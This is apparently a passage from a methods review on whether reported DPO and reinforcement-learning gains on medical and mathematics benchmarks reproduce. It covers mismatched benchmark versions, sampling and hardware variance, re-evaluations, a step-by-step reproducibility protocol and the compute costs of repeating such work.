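Re-scoring cannot show that a poor prompt lowered the starting model's score, because it reuses the same outputs, but it is very useful for judged answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal released their judge's verdicts with the code, prompts and grading rubrics, so anyone can dispute a single verdict without paying to run the judge again. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) used a preview version of GPT-4 as its judge through a commercial service. If the provider withdraws such a model, nobody can repeat the original grading, and saved verdicts become the only record of it.

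If a team releases only the tuned model, others can check its score but not its gain over SFT. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 releases include a checkpoint from each training stage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used these checkpoints to compare the base, SFT, preference-trained and final versions of the same models. It also recorded the exact revision of every checkpoint, a sensible precaution because a developer can replace a model's files without changing its name.

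Repeating the training requires the most material. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO, lists a fairly complete release: training and evaluation code, configuration files, data splits, preprocessing, judge prompts, seeds and the exact evaluation commands. Even with an open recipe, a team can start from the wrong weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the SFT and DPO of a small OLMo 2 model, then found that the released SFT model had started from different weights.

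Publication rules do not guarantee any of this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" but does not require code, according to its checklist, reprinted in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026). Detailed instructions, a checkpoint or access to a hosted model can be enough. Later reviewers then have to find the missing details themselves. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) examined whether published medical gains can be traced to UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. When a paper omitted a setting, the reviewers looked for it in the released code and supplements, and marked it as unresolved if they could not find it.

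### Different tests under the same name

Two teams can report scores on "MedQA" or "medical MMLU" without having asked the same questions. Three of the medical studies discussed earlier made these choices:

| | Zhang and colleagues (*UltraMedical*) | Rahman and colleagues (*MedLLM*) | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | four options | four options | four and five options, as separate tests |
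| MedMCQA | public validation set | public validation set | public validation set |
| PubMedQA | reasoning setting | 500 labelled questions, reasoning setting | half of the 1,000 labelled questions |
| MMLU | six subjects | nine subjects | nine subjects |
| How the model answers without further tuning | writes out its reasoning | most probable option | most probable letter |

The number of options in MedQA can create a gain by itself. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $K$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

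$$A_K = k + \frac{1-k}{K}, \qquad A_4 - A_5 = \frac{1-k}{20}$$

A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average with four options and 60% with five. A team that tests its model on the four-option version of the benchmark and copies a five-option baseline from another paper would report a gain of 2.5 points before doing any training. The five-option version is still in use. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare medical models with their general base models, and notes that the field has no standard evaluation protocol.

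All three studies use MedMCQA's validation set, so their scores may be comparable, but any "test accuracy" they report is accuracy on that set, not on the official test set.

PubMedQA also has an easier setting, which shows the model the abstract's conclusion. The number of questions varies too, and *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used all 1,000 labelled questions instead of 500. If two teams each pick 500 test questions at random from the 1,000, they will have about 250 in common on average, so a paper should publish the question IDs as well as the total.

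Jeong and colleagues used the six MMLU subjects in *UltraMedical* plus high school biology, nutrition and virology, whose questions contain many errors. Rahman and colleagues report nine subjects with 1,862 questions but do not name the subjects.

Baseline scores copied from other papers make these differences harder to see. Zhang and colleagues ran some competing models themselves and took other scores from the literature. Their table lists OpenBioLLM-70B both ways. On professional medicine, its published score is 93.8%, but it scored 87.9% in their own run, which took a majority vote over ten answers. That gap is about 16 questions, yet the two averages over all nine tests differ by only 0.1 points.

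Two teams can use the same questions and still run different evaluations. GPQA-Diamond is a small set of science questions whose text and answer options don't change, but Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* explains that evaluators usually implement their own version of the test, with their own prompt template and sampling settings.

### Evaluation settings, hardware and software

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much such settings matter for nine reasoning models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used the MATH-500 problems and two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has only 40. In the table, temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens.

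| What changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over 20 runs | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster, out of five | 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B model, on AIME |
| Evaluation software, out of two | 4.5 points for one model and none for another, on AIME |

One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can produce a large difference. The paper calls the 15 points a standard deviation, but the standard deviations in its final results are mostly between 3 and 8 points on this test, so 15 is more likely the full spread. Hochlehnert and colleagues got much steadier scores by averaging ten runs, and they recommend at least ten for small tests. *ReasonBENCH* also repeats every evaluation, because a single run doesn't show how much accuracy and cost vary.

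Higher temperatures generally gave better accuracy but less stable scores. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, a DPO paper, reports its main scores at temperature 0 and its error bars at 0.7, and warns that the two sets may not match.

The chat models did best with their own chat template and a prompt written for mathematics, and lost accuracy without the template. Low token limits also reduced accuracy because they cut answers short. The published evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected allowed from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens per answer and sampled from 1 to 64 answers per question.

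A token limit can distort a gain from DPO in particular, because preference training often changes answer length. Sadanandan and Behzadan allowed their medical models 256 tokens, which they considered enough for step-by-step reasoning. If DPO taught a model to write 400-token explanations, that limit would cut off many of its answers but few of the starting model's.

Hardware can change a model's answers even when the weights, prompt and seed stay the same, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of addition depends on the GPU and batch size, so the model's token probabilities differ very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, even at temperature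 0, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

Chance probably accounts for part of the 8-point difference between clusters. One of the small models had a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. With that much variation, ten-run averages from five identical clusters would have a range of about 4 points. The 4.5-point software difference is even weaker evidence, since it amounts to 4 answers out of 90.

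Random variation of this kind shrinks as a test gets longer. A standard deviation of 5 points on 30 questions corresponds to about 0.8 points on the 1,273 questions of MedQA. Rounding should also matter less when the model gives only a letter, because it produces no long chain of reasoning that could diverge. But a bad template or a low token limit affects many questions in the same direction, so a longer test does not reduce the resulting error.

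### Which gains survived the standard evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran published models on rented A100 GPUs, using the same software throughout, the right chat template and settings tuned for each model. They averaged their results over ten runs for the small tests and three for the others.

| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS2 (RL) | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 | 84.9 → 84.1 |
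| | STILL-3 (RL) | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| | FastCuRL (RL) | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| | DeepScaleR (RL) | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B chat | OpenThinker (SFT) | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

They consider DeepScaleR's gain the only robust one from reinforcement learning on the DeepSeek models. Gains from training base models mostly survived, but the developer's own chat version usually scored as well as the trained model or better. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the main exception. The paper describes it as beating the chat version on every test, but the paper's table shows it 3.3 points behind on Minerva. SFT on reasoning written by stronger models produced large gains that also held on AIME 2025.

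Some of these verdicts may be too harsh. The paper's opening figure compares average scores with the spread of single runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.3 points from sampled answers, so sampling alone is unlikely to have produced it. It is less clear whether the gain would hold on other questions, since it was only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

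None of these rows isolates the effect of preference training, and all the tests are in mathematics, so the results do not predict what share of medical gains from DPO would remain.

### Replications from 2026

At least one outside evaluation supports a gain from DPO. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested the released checkpoints of Tülu 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Accuracy was 65.9% after SFT and 82.2% after DPO. This 16-point gain is too large to be sampling error, but there was no matched SFT control, so extra training or better formatting could explain some of it.

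*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained ordinary DPO and its own variant with three seeds each. The variant led by 3.9 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the lead. However, all the runs used the same data, code and evaluation, so a mistake in any of these would affect every run.

The DPO gains on medical exams still seem to have been measured only by the teams that reported them. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* re-tested medical models from several teams, but it compared them with their general base models, so it measured the effect of all their medical training together, not DPO alone. *LayerCheck* (2026), a study of saving and restoring training runs, gives limited evidence of how closely a repeated run might match the original. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on MedQA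 twice, once without interruption and once with a simulated failure and recovery. The two versions differed by 0.02 points on MedMCQA, 0.4 on PubMedQA and 1 on a medical MMLU test. These runs shared their early training, so independent runs would probably differ more.

A repeat will rarely give exactly the same gain, and a smaller one need not contradict the original. If the gain varies between training runs with standard deviation $\tau$, and the original and the repeat average $R_1$ and $R_2$ runs on the same questions, then the difference between their gains has a standard error of at least

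$$\text{SE}(g_2 - g_1) = \tau\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_1}+\frac{1}{R_2}}$$

With $\tau$ at 1 point, one original run and five new ones, the 95% margin is ±2.1 points. Five new runs with an average gain of zero would therefore be compatible with an original gain of 1.4. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a related point about its own small DPO experiment. To show that a method has no useful benefit, a team should first decide what gain would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. An interval that merely includes zero does not show this.

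### A protocol for a reproducible gain

The order of the steps matters, because each one removes a choice that the team could otherwise make after seeing the test scores.

1. Fix the test version and the scoring code. Record the dataset revision, question numbers, number of options, MMLU subjects and treatment of missing answers. Publish this with a date, along with the planned comparison. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) did this before training any of its DPO seeds. Its plan named the recipe, the seeds and a minimum of 200 preference pairs, and set out how to interpret four possible outcomes, one of which was having too little data.
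2. Choose every setting on validation questions. These include β, the learning rate, the checkpoint, and each model's prompt, temperature and token limit. If MedMCQA's validation set is the final test, hold back some training questions for this purpose.
3. Train several seeds of both the DPO model and the matched SFT control, and report all of them. In a test that only asks how often a difference this large would arise if each pair's winner were random, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^R$ for $R$ pairs, or 0.25 with three and 0.03 with six.
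4. Set up the evaluation to save every output. For each answer, keep the full text, the extracted answer, the seed, the token count and whether the model hit the limit. Record the GPU type, batch size and software versions too, ideally in a container, a package that lets others run the same software.
5. Open the test set once, and run all the models on the same hardware. If a bug then forces a change, publish the scores from before and after it.
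6. Publish the question-level results. A file with one row per question, model, seed and sampled answer is enough for others to count the discordant questions, try a second extractor or recalculate the interval.

Answers about clinical notes may quote a patient's record, so a team may be able to publish only question numbers and marks for such data. Posting exam questions with their answers also gives future models another copy to train on, which can contaminate the test. Putting the files in a password-protected archive, with the password in the accompanying instructions, makes accidental copying less likely.

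### Costs and priorities

The estimates below assume an 8-billion-parameter model, 500-token answers and an A100 GPU that rents for $2 an hour and generates 2,500 tokens a second across many questions at once. Actual speeds and prices vary considerably.

| Task | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Re-score saved outputs with a program | minutes on a laptop |
| One model, one pass through MedQA | 4 minutes on one GPU |
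| Three models, five answers per question, all nine *UltraMedical* tests | 6 hours, or $12 |
| One DPO run on 100,000 pairs | 20 to 40 GPU-hours, or $40 to $80 |
| New data on the scale of *UltraMedical* | about $20,000 |

The DPO figure comes from a standard approximation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the frozen reference model adds two more. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

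$$\text{operations} \approx 8ND = 8 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.2\times10^{8}) \approx 7.7\times10^{18}$$

where 100,000 pairs contain two texts of about 600 tokens each, including the question. At 40% of its maximum speed, an A100 needs about 17 hours for this, and real runs are usually less efficient. Five DPO runs and five SFT controls would cost at most about $800. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on model calls to write and label their data. They released that data, so a second team can repeat the preference stage for a small fraction of the original cost.

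A team with little computing power should start by comparing the paper's score for the starting model with the score its developer published. This requires no computing, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found most of the weak baselines in the seven papers they examined this way. They also asked that future papers release model weights and the output for every question. If the outputs are public, the team should re-score them next. If not, it can run the starting model on MedQA with the model's recommended prompt, which may be enough to show that the baseline was too low.

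The money saved by shortening the test isn't worth the loss of reliability. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking of models that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. When a score does not reproduce, Verma first checks the sample size, the sampling settings and the answer extractor. For a medical exam, the benchmark version and the chat template also need checking.

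If the team can afford training, it should use the original starting model and the released preference pairs, and include a matched SFT control. Repeating the recipe on a much smaller model is cheaper, and a gain there would suggest that the method works beyond the original model. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the smaller model might lack the medical knowledge that DPO brought out in the larger one.
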